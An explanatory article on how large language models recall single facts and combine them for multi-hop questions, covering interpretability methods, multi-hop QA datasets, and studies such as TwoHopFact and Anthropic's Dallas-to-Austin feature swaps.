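# Multi-step reasoning in large language models: retrieving and combining facts, chain-of-thought and tree-of-thought

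## How a language model stores facts and produces an answer

Multi-step reasoning means answering a question that depends on an intermediate result the question does not state. To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a person has to work out that the singer is Stevie Wonder and then recall his mother's name. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often have both facts stored but still answer incorrectly when they must respond immediately. They tend to do better when they first write out the intermediate steps, a method called chain-of-thought. On some problems they do better still when a search procedure compares several possible next steps, which is called tree-of-thought. Knowing how a model handles one fact helps explain why it fails to combine two and why writing out the steps helps.

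### From text to the next token

Given some text, a language model computes how probable each possible next token is. A token is a whole word or a fragment of one, and models differ in how they split text into tokens. One version of Meta's Llama 3.1 needs four tokens for "Colosseum", according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a browser tool for showing non-experts the inside of a model.

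The model turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and sends these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every token position, and each updated vector is called a hidden state. Developers fix the number of layers when they design the model. The largest GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 48 layers, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 has 32.

A layer contains two components, and each adds something to the state that it receives:

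new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights over that position and all earlier ones, then adds to it a weighted mixture of the information they hold. A mask sets the weights of later positions to zero. The feed-forward part, which many papers call the MLP, works on each position separately.

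Much of the recall of facts seems to happen in the feed-forward part, which multiplies the hidden state by one matrix, applies a function that damps weak responses, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) pointed out that this is almost the same calculation as a memory lookup. Each row of the first matrix is a key that responds when the hidden state matches some pattern. Each response scales a stored vector in the second matrix, and the layer adds the scaled vectors to the hidden state.

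*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) describes an idealised case, the sentence "Michael Jordan plays". Attention first copies information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". A feed-forward layer there responds to the two names occurring together and brings in whatever the weights associate with the pair, such as playing basketball or the Chicago Bulls. The prompt doesn't mention basketball, so the name triggers the recall of information stored in the weights.

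After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 in GPT-2) and rescales the scores into probabilities. Software then picks a token, often the most probable one. Each run through all the layers is called a forward pass and produces one token. To get the next token, the software appends the chosen one to the text and runs the model again. A model that has to begin its answer immediately therefore has one forward pass to find it, and that pass uses the same number of layers for hard and easy questions.

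### Stored facts and facts in the prompt

The matrices just described are made up of weights, which are numbers learned in training. Pretraining adjusts the weights on an enormous quantity of text so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. For instance, the chat model Vicuna is Meta's LLaMA fine-tuned on instructions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts, a procedure scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. The weights do not change during ordinary use.

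A model can get a fact from its weights or from the prompt. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", which a model can complete with "Lula" from its weights, even though the prompt doesn't contain the name. If the text has already stated that Stevie Wonder's mother is Lula, attention can carry the name over from the earlier position, and the model needs no stored knowledge of the singer.

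Later experiments rely heavily on the difference between facts given in the prompt and facts stored in the weights. A fact in the prompt is present from the first layer on, at a position that every later position can attend to. A stored fact has to be retrieved during the forward pass, which requires the right hidden state to arise at a layer whose weights hold the association. A model may therefore handle a chain of facts well when the prompt lists them and badly when it has to recall them itself.

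### Three tools for looking inside

Hidden states are lists of thousands of numbers that people can't interpret directly. Researchers use several methods to understand them, and three are common in work on multi-step questions.

The logit lens applies the conversion that normally follows the last layer to a hidden state from an earlier layer, which turns that state into a prediction of a word. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the lens at layer 20, on the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. The method takes little compute, but it can mislead. A word that ranks first at layer 10 may drop out of the top predictions by the last layer, and a model may rely on information that never shows up as a top-ranked word. On some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo, the lens doesn't give plausible predictions at all, according to *Eliciting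 Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023).

Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to describe a hidden state in words. The researcher runs the model on a source prompt and saves one hidden state. A second prompt lists names with short descriptions and ends in a placeholder. The researcher puts the saved state in the placeholder's position and lets the model continue the text. For "Diana, Princess of Wales", the state at the last word in layers 1 and 2 of Vicuna produced "Country in the United Kingdom". The state at layer 4 produced a title held by female sovereigns or queens consort, and the state at layer 6 was the first to produce a description of Diana herself. So the model takes several layers to identify whom a name refers to. The layers after the one where the state is inserted keep computing and may add information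 of their own, so the description may contain more than the saved state did.

Activation patching tests whether a hidden state affects the model's answer. The researcher runs the model on two similar prompts and, during the second run, replaces one hidden state with the corresponding state from the first. Lincroft and colleagues took the layer-20 state at "Tower" and inserted it into the run on "The Colosseum is in the city of", and the model's answer changed from Rome to Paris.

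Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the direction of the swap matters. If copying a state from a run with a correct answer into a run on a different prompt restores that answer, the state was sufficient to produce it. Copying a state from the altered prompt's run into the correct run tests whether the state it overwrites was necessary. The results can disagree because models contain backups. If two components do the same job, overwriting one may change little, even though the model normally uses it. A patching result also covers only the difference between the two prompts. Swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre isolates how the model handles the landmark, not how it handles what the two sentences share.

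### How a model recalls one fact

The standard account of how models recall facts comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). Geva, Bastings and colleagues studied GPT-2 and GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers, on about 1,200 incomplete statements each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the correct completion is "Apple". They kept only statements that the model completed correctly, so the account describes successful recall. For "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", the account runs as follows.

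The early layers build up a description of the subject at the last token of its name, here "Wonder", because only there can attention draw on the whole name. Feed-forward layers then add many kinds of associations, none of them dominant. When Geva and colleagues read such states with the logit lens, the top words for the American footballer Joe Montana included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". Across subjects, they measured the share of the top 50 words that also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. This share rose through the layers to nearly half at the last token of the name, and stayed much lower at other positions. Switching off ten consecutive early feed-forward layers reduced the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%.

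The relation, "the mother of", also has to reach the final position, "is", where the model makes its prediction. Geva and colleagues tested this by blocking attention from the final position to chosen earlier positions over a few neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking the words outside the name lowered the probability of the right answer by 35–45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. Blocking the name lowered it by up to 60%, in the middle and upper layers. The final position appears to take in the relation first and the subject afterwards.

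Attention in the upper layers then extracts the attribute needed to complete the prompt. In 68% of the GPT-2 statements, at least one attention update to the final position had the eventual answer as its top word, compared with 31% for feed-forward updates. The right word ranked around thousandth on average in the subject's own hidden state, so the attention layers do more than copy a ready answer. For the Stevie Wonder prompt, this is where "Lula" (or its first token, if the model splits the name) would rank above everything else that the early layers had gathered about him.

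Attention only reads backwards, so the hidden state at "Mozart's" is identical in "Mozart's mother is" and "Mozart's father is" and can't contain a decision between Maria and Leopold. In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) found that the 32-layer Llama-2 7B gathers general facts about the person in roughly layers 7 to 20 and combines them with the relation in layers 20 to 31, at the relation word and the final position. In "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", the relation comes first, so the state at "Wonder" could in principle already depend on it. But Geva and colleagues found that subject information reached the final position in the same range of layers with both word orders.

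The outline has held up fairly well. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, still describe it as the canonical picture, with the refinement that several mechanisms at different positions add their contributions together. The details vary more than the outline suggests, both between names and between types of model. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), a patching study, found that the last token of the name was usually decisive, but it also found exceptions, such as Madame de Montesson, where the word that mattered was "Madame". *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed the role of early feed-forward layers in GPT-type models, but found factual associations more concentrated in attention in models built like Alibaba's Qwen.

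The idea that a given fact is stored in a given layer has held up worst. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, measured how much processing the subject's name needs, using 2,000 prompts for each of two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and the 36-layer Qwen3 8B. They froze the name's hidden states at some layer, passed them unchanged to all higher layers, and looked for the earliest layer at which the model still gave the same answer. On average this was about layer 5 in Llama and layer 8 in Qwen, though some facts took until layer 15 or even 20.

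Hochman and colleagues then looked for layers they could take out of the process by replacing their states with those from a sentence about a different person. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they filled the layers under test with states from the same sentence about Bill Gates and checked whether the model still answered "German". Nearly every fact needed several layers, often with gaps between them. In about 80% of cases, a different set of layers, usually deeper in the network, could do the same job. They say they don't know whether a model ever uses these backup routes in an undisturbed run. Still, because the backups exist, a small effect from removing one component may not show that it plays no part.

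The average of layer 5 applies only to the positions of the name and doesn't mean that recall ends that early. When Hochman and colleagues let the name reach its finished state and then overwrote that state in the layers above, the model lost the right answer in more than 99% of cases, so the upper layers were still using it.

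## What makes a question multi-step

To say exactly how a multi-step question depends on its unstated intermediate result, researchers write each fact as a small function. A relation r, such as "mother", takes an entity e and returns another entity e′:

r(e) = e′

For example, mother(Stevie Wonder) = Lula. An entity can be a person, song or country, and in many datasets also a year or number. The notation works only if the relation has a single answer. A person has one mother but may have several children, so Yang and colleagues kept to facts in which e′ is the only answer or the best-known one.

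Two facts form a chain if one of them ends at the entity where the other begins:

r1(e1) = e2 and r2(e2) = e3, so r2(r1(e1)) = e3

The prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" poses a two-hop question, where a hop is a step from one entity to another by a relation. The first hop goes from the song "Superstition" (e1, the head entity) by the relation "singer" (r1) to Stevie Wonder (e2, the bridge entity). The second goes from Stevie Wonder by the relation "mother" (r2) to Lula (e3, the answer entity). The prompt names the song but only describes the singer, so a solver needs to identify him before his mother, even though "mother" comes first in the prompt.

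Longer chains work the same way. A k-hop question has k relations, and each result feeds the next relation:

e(i+1) = ri(ei) for i = 1, …, k

The answer is the last entity in the chain, and the k − 1 entities between the head entity and the answer are bridge entities. "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" is a three-hop question from MuSiQue, a 2021 dataset. Giles died in Belfast, Belfast is in Northern Ireland, and Northern Ireland uses the pound sterling.

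A solver has to retrieve each fact in such a chain and compose the facts in the right order, which means using the result of one as the input to the next. The order can change the answer even when the relations stay the same. For example, the spouse of Abraham Lincoln's mother was his father, Thomas Lincoln, while the mother of his spouse was his mother-in-law, Eliza Parker.

Asking about each fact separately shows which of the two demands a model failed to meet. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, used the query "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They checked whether a model could complete "The performer of Imagine is" with John Lennon and "The spouse of John Lennon is" with Yoko Ono. If it gets both right but the combined query wrong, the error isn't due to missing knowledge.

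### Different kinds of multi-step question

In serial retrieval, one lookup needs the result of another. To name the element whose atomic number equals Mozart's age at death, a solver first has to find the age, 35, and then look up the element with that number, bromine. In parallel retrieval, neither lookup needs the other's result. For example, adding Mozart's age at death to the atomic number of uranium takes two facts, 35 and 92, which a model could in principle retrieve in the same layers and add afterwards. It can't retrieve both facts in the same layers for the bromine question, because the second lookup depends on the first.

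Many questions require both chaining facts and comparing them. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) includes questions such as "Which movie has the director born first, La La Land or Tenet?" Answering this takes two hops for each film, from the film to its director and from the director to a birth date, and then a comparison of the two dates.

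*MuSiQue* (Trivedi et al., 2021) represents multi-step questions as graphs. Each node is a sub-question, called a hop, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the second sub-question needs the answer to the first. One four-hop question is about the number of Germans in a former colony. The solver must find Aruba's continent (South America) and the country where Prazeres is (Portugal), use both to identify the colony as Brazil, and then find the number of Germans living there. The first two steps are independent, so the longest chain of dependent steps is three. For a network with a fixed number of layers, the length of that chain probably matters more than the total number of facts.

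A model can reach the answer through explicit or latent reasoning. It reasons explicitly if it first writes that the singer of "Superstition" is Stevie Wonder and then names his mother. It reasons latently if it answers "Lula" at once and has combined the two facts inside the network. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, define latent reasoning as recalling and combining learned facts without writing the intermediate result. One of their queries is about the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. If a model writes "1984" before "United States", its answer doesn't count as latent.

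The facts may come from the model's weights or from the prompt, whether or not the model writes out its steps. Zhang (2024), in *Large Language Models Still Face Challenges in Multi-Hop Reasoning with External Knowledge*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 100 two-hop questions and let it reason in writing. It answered 83% correctly when the prompt contained exactly the facts it needed, and 40% when it had to supply them itself. One question was about the founding year of the special forces unit behind a failed raid called Operation Cold Comfort. The model answered 1977 without the supporting texts, but with them it identified the unit as the SAS and correctly answered 1941. Errors like this may come from a missing fact, so a low score on two-hop questions doesn't by itself show that a model can't combine facts.

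In all these examples, the question determines the next step. After finding the singer of "Superstition", the only sensible move is to look up his mother. In other problems, the solver has to choose the steps. One example is making 24 from the numbers 2, 3, 5 and 12, using each once with ordinary arithmetic. One solution is 12 / (3 − 5/2). There are six pairs of numbers to start with and up to six results for each pair, so there are up to 36 first moves, and most don't lead to 24. A solver can do every calculation correctly and still fail because it started with the wrong pair.

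*The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 300 papers, lists multi-hop and mathematical reasoning as separate kinds. The boundary isn't sharp, since some mathematical problems have only one possible sequence of steps and some factual questions leave open which facts are relevant. Still, the difference affects which method is likely to help. Writing down intermediate results makes sense for both, but searching over alternative steps is mainly useful when more than one step is plausible.

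### From reading documents to recalling facts

Much of this vocabulary comes from research on reading comprehension, in which programs answer questions about supplied texts. By 2017, programs were good at finding answers stated in a single sentence or paragraph. In *Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents*, Welbl, Stenetorp and Riedel (2017) built questions whose answers were spread over several texts. For their WikiHop dataset, they took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and removed cases where the Wikipedia article about the question's subject already stated the answer.

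To answer one WikiHop question, a solver has to find which country the Hanging Gardens of Mumbai are in. The article about the gardens says that they are in Mumbai, and another article says that Mumbai is in India. The question contains only one relation, "country", but it takes two hops because neither article says that the gardens are in India. In a companion dataset, MedHop, a solver has to infer drug interactions from proteins described in separate research abstracts.

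Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) wanted more natural questions for *HotpotQA*. They showed crowd workers pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs, usually joined by a hyperlink, and collected about 113,000 questions that needed both. To answer their example, "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?", a reader must first identify Thom Yorke, whom they called a bridge entity. They counted any question that required reasoning over more than one document as multi-hop, so not every multi-hop question is a chain. In a sample of 100 questions, 42% required the reader to identify a bridge entity first, 27% compared two entities, and 15% asked for something that met several conditions, such as the former Pittsburgh Pirates player nicknamed "The Cobra".

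A question designed to require two documents does not always require two steps. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, discuss a HotpotQA question about the former name of an animal. The reader is supposed to identify the animal by finding out which species a particular nature reserve protects. However, only one of the ten paragraphs supplied with the question describes an animal, the bonobo, and it gives the former name, pygmy chimpanzee, so the reader can answer without using the information about the reserve.

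Min and colleagues examined 100 HotpotQA bridge questions and judged that only 27 needed more than one hop. When they withheld one of the two necessary paragraphs from human readers, the readers' score for word overlap with the right answer fell only from 87 to 82 out of 100. They concluded that whether a question is multi-hop depends on the evidence provided as well as the question. A question that needs one hop might need two if the paragraphs included a second plausible answer.

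MuSiQue was designed to make each later step of a question depend on the answer to an earlier one. Trivedi and colleagues joined existing one-hop questions into about 25,000 questions of two to four hops. For instance, "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" combines a question about who the first president was (Sam Nujoma) with one about who succeeded him. To test the dependence, they removed the earlier answer from the later sub-question and dropped the pair if a trained model could still answer it.

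*MuSiQue* uses a simple calculation to show why a model might score better by skipping steps. Suppose a model gets each step right 90% of the time and the errors are independent. It then completes all four steps of a four-hop question about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). If it could guess the last answer without the earlier ones 70% of the time, it would score better by skipping the earlier steps. The MuSiQue dataset is still in use, and *Compositional Self-Improvement* (November 2026) tests models on its 2,417 answerable development questions.

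In all these datasets the evidence is a set of texts, so researchers can count the hops by counting the texts a solver needs. *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation* (Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt, 2022) defines the task in roughly this way. Given a question and a set of contexts, two or more of the contexts must together establish the answer. The survey calls the notion of a hop ambiguous because a context can be a document, a sentence or a database entry.

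Large language models made it possible to ask multi-step questions without supplying any texts. *Memory Injections* (2023) took pairs of linked facts from Ho and colleagues' reading dataset and turned them into bare prompts, such as one for the country of citizenship of the director of the film *Lilli's Marriage*. The model has to supply both facts from its weights. Researchers can inspect all the text in a ten-paragraph reading test, but they can't list everything a model has stored about a subject.

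### Cases that are hard to count

The number of hops in a question depends on what the solver already has stored. "Where was the 17th US president born?" has two hops if the solver must first identify Andrew Johnson, the bridge entity, and then recall his birthplace. But writers refer to presidents by number so often that a model may treat "17th US president" as another name for Johnson. Models take several layers to process even ordinary names, such as "Diana, Princess of Wales". If a model processes "17th US president" in the same way, the supposed first hop requires no extra computation.

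The same doubt applies to one of the handwritten prompts in *Memory Injections*, "The biggest church in the world is in the city of". The one-hop version uses the name St. Peter's Basilica instead, but a model that has often seen the two phrases together may treat them as equivalent. Sometimes the head entity reveals the bridge entity. Yang, Kassner and colleagues excluded questions that require knowing which country the University of Washington is in, because the name more or less reveals it.

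A model may also have memorised the link between the two ends of the chain. "Imagine" and Yoko Ono occur together so often that a model might produce her name without identifying John Lennon. This shortcut can let the model answer a two-hop question as if it had only one hop. To detect it, Biran and colleagues also tried the prompt "The spouse of Imagine is", which makes no sense for a song. If a model still answered Yoko Ono, they removed the query for that model.

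Long chains can have a similar problem even when nobody has written about the two ends together. Many relations, such as "country of birth", map many entities to a few, so after several of them only a handful of answers may remain possible. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) found that the last few relations in a long chain could almost determine the answer, which let a model skip the early hops. To prevent this, the study used an artificial world of 200 entities and 10 relations in which no relation maps two entities to the same one. Chains that follow the same relations from different entities then end at different entities, so knowing only the last relations doesn't narrow down the answer.

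A question can take two steps even when it names only one relation. Ho and colleagues generated questions of this kind from 28 rules, such as "the mother of a person's spouse is that person's mother-in-law". To find Abraham Lincoln's maternal grandfather, a solver can go from Lincoln to his mother, Nancy Hanks Lincoln, and then to her father, James Hanks. The rule-based questions average 8.4 words, compared with 11.4 for questions that spell out both relations, so wording is a poor guide to the number of steps. "Grandmother" is also ambiguous, because a person has two. The Lincoln question takes one step if a model can recall his maternal grandfather directly, and two if it can recall only who people's parents are.

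The Billy Giles question contains a hop that its wording doesn't mention. MuSiQue counts a step from Belfast to Northern Ireland, but anyone who knows what money people use in Belfast can skip it. *HopRefusalBench* (2026), a test for AI systems that search for information, is stricter and counts a hop only if the question contains a clue that would force a solver to take it. By that rule, the question probably has two hops rather than MuSiQue's three.

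The number of hops a question requires can differ from the number a model takes to answer it. In *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025) count both the documents that the reference solution needs and the documents that the model uses in its written reasoning. The model's count was often higher. Latent reasoning leaves no written record to count from, and *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) describes it as unclear whether models split a k-hop query into single steps or encode the combined relation as one.

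It seems best to separate the number of hops in a question from the steps a model takes to answer it. The number of hops depends on which facts are listed as one-step. If the list includes singer(Superstition) and mother(Stevie Wonder), the question about Lula has two hops. Whether a particular model identifies Stevie Wonder as an intermediate step has to be tested, and a correct answer alone doesn't show that it does.

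## Do models take both steps internally? The first DeepMind and UCL study

Researchers have to examine a model's hidden states to test whether it identifies Stevie Wonder before answering "Lula". Yang and colleagues, from Google DeepMind, UCL, Google Research and Tel Aviv University, did this in February 2024, testing each hop separately. For the first hop, they tested whether the description "the singer of 'Superstition'" makes a model recall Stevie Wonder. For the second, they tested whether recalling him more strongly makes the model rely more on what it has stored about his mother.

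The researchers were looking for signs of a two-step route, even if a parallel shortcut decides the answer. Whether such a route exists still matters in practice, for example for model editing, in which researchers change a stored fact by altering a model's weights. If a model derives combined facts from single ones, correcting who sings a song also corrects the answer about the singer's mother, but if it has memorised each combination separately, the old answer about the mother remains.

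Yang and colleagues used Wikidata to build TwoHopFact, a dataset of 45,595 two-hop prompts, each paired with a one-hop prompt that names the bridge entity, such as "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The prompts cover 52 types of fact combination, including the mother of a song's singer, the birthplace of a country's president and the stock exchange that lists a video game's developer. The types vary in size, with 31 prompts about the spouse of a company's chief executive and 3,761 about the country where a game developer has its headquarters.

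They chose well-known entities and, for facts that change, used what was true on 1 January 2022 to match the models' training period. They also excluded chains whose head and bridge entities are the same, because a model could then copy the name from the prompt. They tested the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of LLaMA-2, which Meta released in 2023.

### Testing the first hop

To measure how strongly a model recalls the bridge entity, Yang and colleagues defined an entity recall score. They applied the logit lens to the hidden state at the end of the description, here the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'", and took the log probability of the first token of the bridge entity's name:

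recall score of e2 at layer l = log softmax(LayerNorm(x_l) · W_U), read at the first token of e2

Here x_l is the hidden state after layer l. The model normally uses LayerNorm (a rescaling), the matrix W_U and softmax to turn its final state into probabilities. A result closer to zero means stronger recall.

A single score is hard to interpret, because a common name may get a fairly high probability in any context. Yang and colleagues therefore took a prompt that describes somebody else, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Thriller' is", and replaced "Thriller" with "Superstition". If the score for Stevie Wonder rose, they counted the prompt as a success for the first hop. If the model did not distinguish between the descriptions, the score would still rise in about half the prompts by chance.

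The "Thriller" test is called entity substitution because it changes the head entity. A second version, relation substitution, keeps the song and changes the relation, for example to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". This version is harder to pass by association, because the song title appears in both prompts. A model that merely links "Superstition" with Stevie Wonder would do well on entity substitution, but the link would not help it on relation substitution.

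To check that the score measures recall, the researchers used prompts that end in a comma, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition',". A writer can naturally continue this phrase with the singer's name. In most middle and late layers of the 7B model, raising the recall score usually made the model more likely to write that name next.

### Testing the second hop

If a model uses what it has stored about Stevie Wonder, its response to the two-hop prompt should resemble its response to "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The consistency score measures this resemblance:

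consistency = −½ H(p2, p1) − ½ H(p1, p2), where H(q, p) = −Σ p_i log q_i

p2 is the model's probability distribution over the next token after the two-hop prompt, and p1 is the distribution after the one-hop prompt. H(p, q) is the cross-entropy, which is large when q gives little probability to tokens that are likely under p. The score averages both directions so that the two prompts count equally, and a higher score means more similar responses.

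Yang and colleagues preferred this measure to counting correct answers because a model can carry out the second hop and still be wrong. For example, a model may have stored the wrong name for Stevie Wonder's mother. If it gives that name in response to both prompts, it has probably used what it stored about him, but a count of correct answers would miss this.

To find out whether recall of the bridge entity affects consistency, they changed the hidden state directly:

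new x_l = x_l + α · ∇recall(x_l)

The gradient, ∇recall(x_l), is the direction in which a small change to the hidden state raises the recall score fastest, and α sets the size of the change. The researchers then computed whether the consistency score starts to rise or fall as α grows from zero, and counted the prompt as a success for the second hop if it starts to rise. An untrained model with random weights succeeded about half the time, as expected.

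They also checked the consistency score by adding parts of the chain to the prompt. Consistency was lowest for the plain two-hop prompt and highest when the prompt stated that the singer of "Superstition" is Stevie Wonder, which left the model only his mother to recall. When the prompt also gave the mother's name, consistency fell somewhat, presumably because the model could copy the name instead of recalling it.

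### Results for the two hops

The table gives the share of prompts that passed each test at each model's best layer. Chance is 0.5.

| Model | First hop, entity substitution | First hop, relation substitution | Second hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.61 |

Half of the prompts would pass even if the model recalled nothing, so a share of 0.71 doesn't mean that the model identified the singer in 71% of prompts. If the model recalled the bridge entity in some prompts and passed half of the rest by chance, 0.71 would correspond to recall in about 42% of prompts, and 0.78 to about 56%. By the same calculation, the second-hop results correspond to between 22% and 30%.

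Evidence for the first hop grew stronger with model size, particularly under relation substitution. In the 70B model, the two versions of the test gave almost the same result, which suggests that its recall depends on the whole description and not just on the title. Results also varied widely between types of question. With relation substitution, the 70B model passed in more than 80% of prompts for 38 of the 52 types, compared with 21 types for the 7B model. For prompts about the president of the country with a particular national anthem, the 70B model passed the entity version every time.

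The 7B model's peak of 0.71 is weaker evidence of two-step reasoning than it looks, because it came at the last of the model's 32 layers. The recall score there is the probability that the next word will be the singer's name. To take both steps, the model would have to recall the singer in an earlier layer, so that later layers could use this information to find his mother.

The second hop didn't improve with size, and the number of types that passed in more than 80% of prompts fell from ten in the 7B model to five in the 70B model. Ofir Press and colleagues had earlier found that the compositionality gap, the share of questions a model gets wrong even though it answers each single fact correctly, didn't shrink as models grew. Yang and colleagues suggest that the second-hop result may explain this finding. The gap would be expected to persist if larger models get better at identifying the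 singer but not at using him to find his mother.

To look for the complete two-step route, Yang and colleagues measured the share of prompts that passed both tests at the same layer. The share expected by chance was 0.25. In the 7B model, it peaked at 0.46 with entity substitution and 0.38 with relation substitution. Only the relation substitution result improved with model size, reaching 0.43 in the 70B model.

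These joint results are about what one would see if passing the first test were unrelated to passing the second, so they add less than they seem to. Multiplying the separate peaks for the 7B model gives 0.71 × 0.64 = 0.45 and 0.63 × 0.64 = 0.40, close to the measured 0.46 and 0.38. The comparison is rough because the separate peaks come from different layers.

The evidence is stronger for some types of question. Yang and colleagues set a threshold of 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8) for the share of prompts that pass both tests, and up to 12 of the 52 types (23%) exceeded it. The abstract describes the models as using the two-step route in more than 80% of prompts of these types, but the threshold requires only that more than 64% pass both tests. One type that asks for a country's national anthem exceeded the threshold in all three models and with both substitutions.

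### What the design can and cannot show

The study supports the claim that these models have a two-step route for some kinds of question, but it doesn't show that the route determines the answer. The second-hop test records only whether consistency starts to rise, so a tiny improvement counts as much as one that changes the model's output. The study also doesn't measure how many two-hop questions the models answer correctly.

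The design may also miss reasoning that occurs. It examines one layer at a time, although a model could spread the first hop over several layers. It looks for the bridge entity only at the end of the description, and it checks only the first token of the name, so it can't distinguish Stevie Wonder from another Stevie. The logit lens may also miss information that the model uses. Yang and colleagues therefore think their figures may be a lower bound. That is plausible, but the bound isn't strict, because some successes may reflect associations rather than two-step reasoning.

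### Swapping Texas for California

A more direct test replaces the bridge entity with a different one and checks whether the answer changes to match. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues ran this test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Here Dallas is the head entity, Texas is the bridge entity and Austin is the answer entity.

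Finding "Texas" inside the network is difficult because most neurons, the individual units of the feed-forward layers, respond to many unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for those layers that contains 30 million features. Each feature is rarely active and often corresponds to a recognisable concept, which researchers can name by reading the texts that activate the feature. The substitute uses the original model's attention weights for the prompt and includes error terms for whatever it fails to reproduce.

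They then calculated how strongly each active feature affects the other features and the answer. They removed the minor features and grouped those with related meanings by hand to produce an attribution graph. In the graph for the Dallas prompt, Dallas features activate Texas features, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also contains signs of a shortcut that reaches "Austin" without the intermediate step.

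An attribution graph describes the substitute, so it only suggests how the original model works. Lindsey and colleagues tested this by suppressing groups of features in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, but the features that prompt the model to name a capital changed little, and the model answered with the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features that prompt it to name a capital, it gave answers that weren't capitals.

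For the swap, the researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". They made similar swaps with other places, and had to activate the new features more strongly when the place wasn't a US state.

The swap provides evidence the nudges in the LLaMA-2 study couldn't provide. The second hop finds the capital of Texas. When the researchers changed its input to California and left the rest of the prompt alone, the model found California's capital, Sacramento. A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain this, because that link doesn't involve Sacramento.

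However, the Dallas experiment used one carefully chosen question. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they describe their examples as a biased sample that shows only that certain mechanisms exist. The Dallas experiment was a much stronger test than the one on TwoHopFact, but it covered very few prompts, compared with 45,595 in TwoHopFact.

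### Repeating the experiment on more questions

Several studies in 2026 extended the Dallas experiment to more questions and to models with public weights. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 50 questions about state capitals, working with the model's own neurons without training a substitute for them. For the Dallas question they found 257 influential neurons, picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, which matched the groups in Claude. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model still named a state capital, but for a different state.

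They then adjusted a single neuron, which responds to the word "is" in statements about state capitals, across all 50 questions. This changed the most probable answer from the capital to the state in most cases. For these questions, the model had the bridge entity available and gave it as the answer when the second step failed. *ADAG* (2026), which groups the neurons automatically, found a similar result for the Dallas question in the same model. Intervening on one group gave "Texas" a probability of 93%, while intervening on many other groups barely changed the output.

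There is also strong evidence for the first step across a larger set of questions. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had a language model group the features in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They used 100 questions about capitals, half with a US state as the bridge entity and half with a country. The automatic grouping found the bridge entity in 97 questions, and a manual check found it in two of the other three. Switching off the bridge entity's features lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling their activity raised it. This held even for questions that the model originally got wrong, which suggests that it had often found the state or country but hadn't used it strongly enough.

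*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) traced 100 two-hop questions in GPT-2 Large and found that answering them depends on feed-forward layers in the middle of the network as well as the early ones that standard model-editing methods usually change. This may be one reason why an edited fact often doesn't carry over to questions that build on it.

Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) report the most extensive series of swaps in *MicroLens*, a study of Gemma-3-4B, a newer Google model. They asked for the capital of the state or country that contains a given city. The model answered 25 of 46 questions about US cities correctly and 30 of 51 about cities elsewhere. In most of its errors, it either named the state or country instead of the capital, such as "Florida" for Tampa or "Switzerland" for Zurich, or repeated the city.

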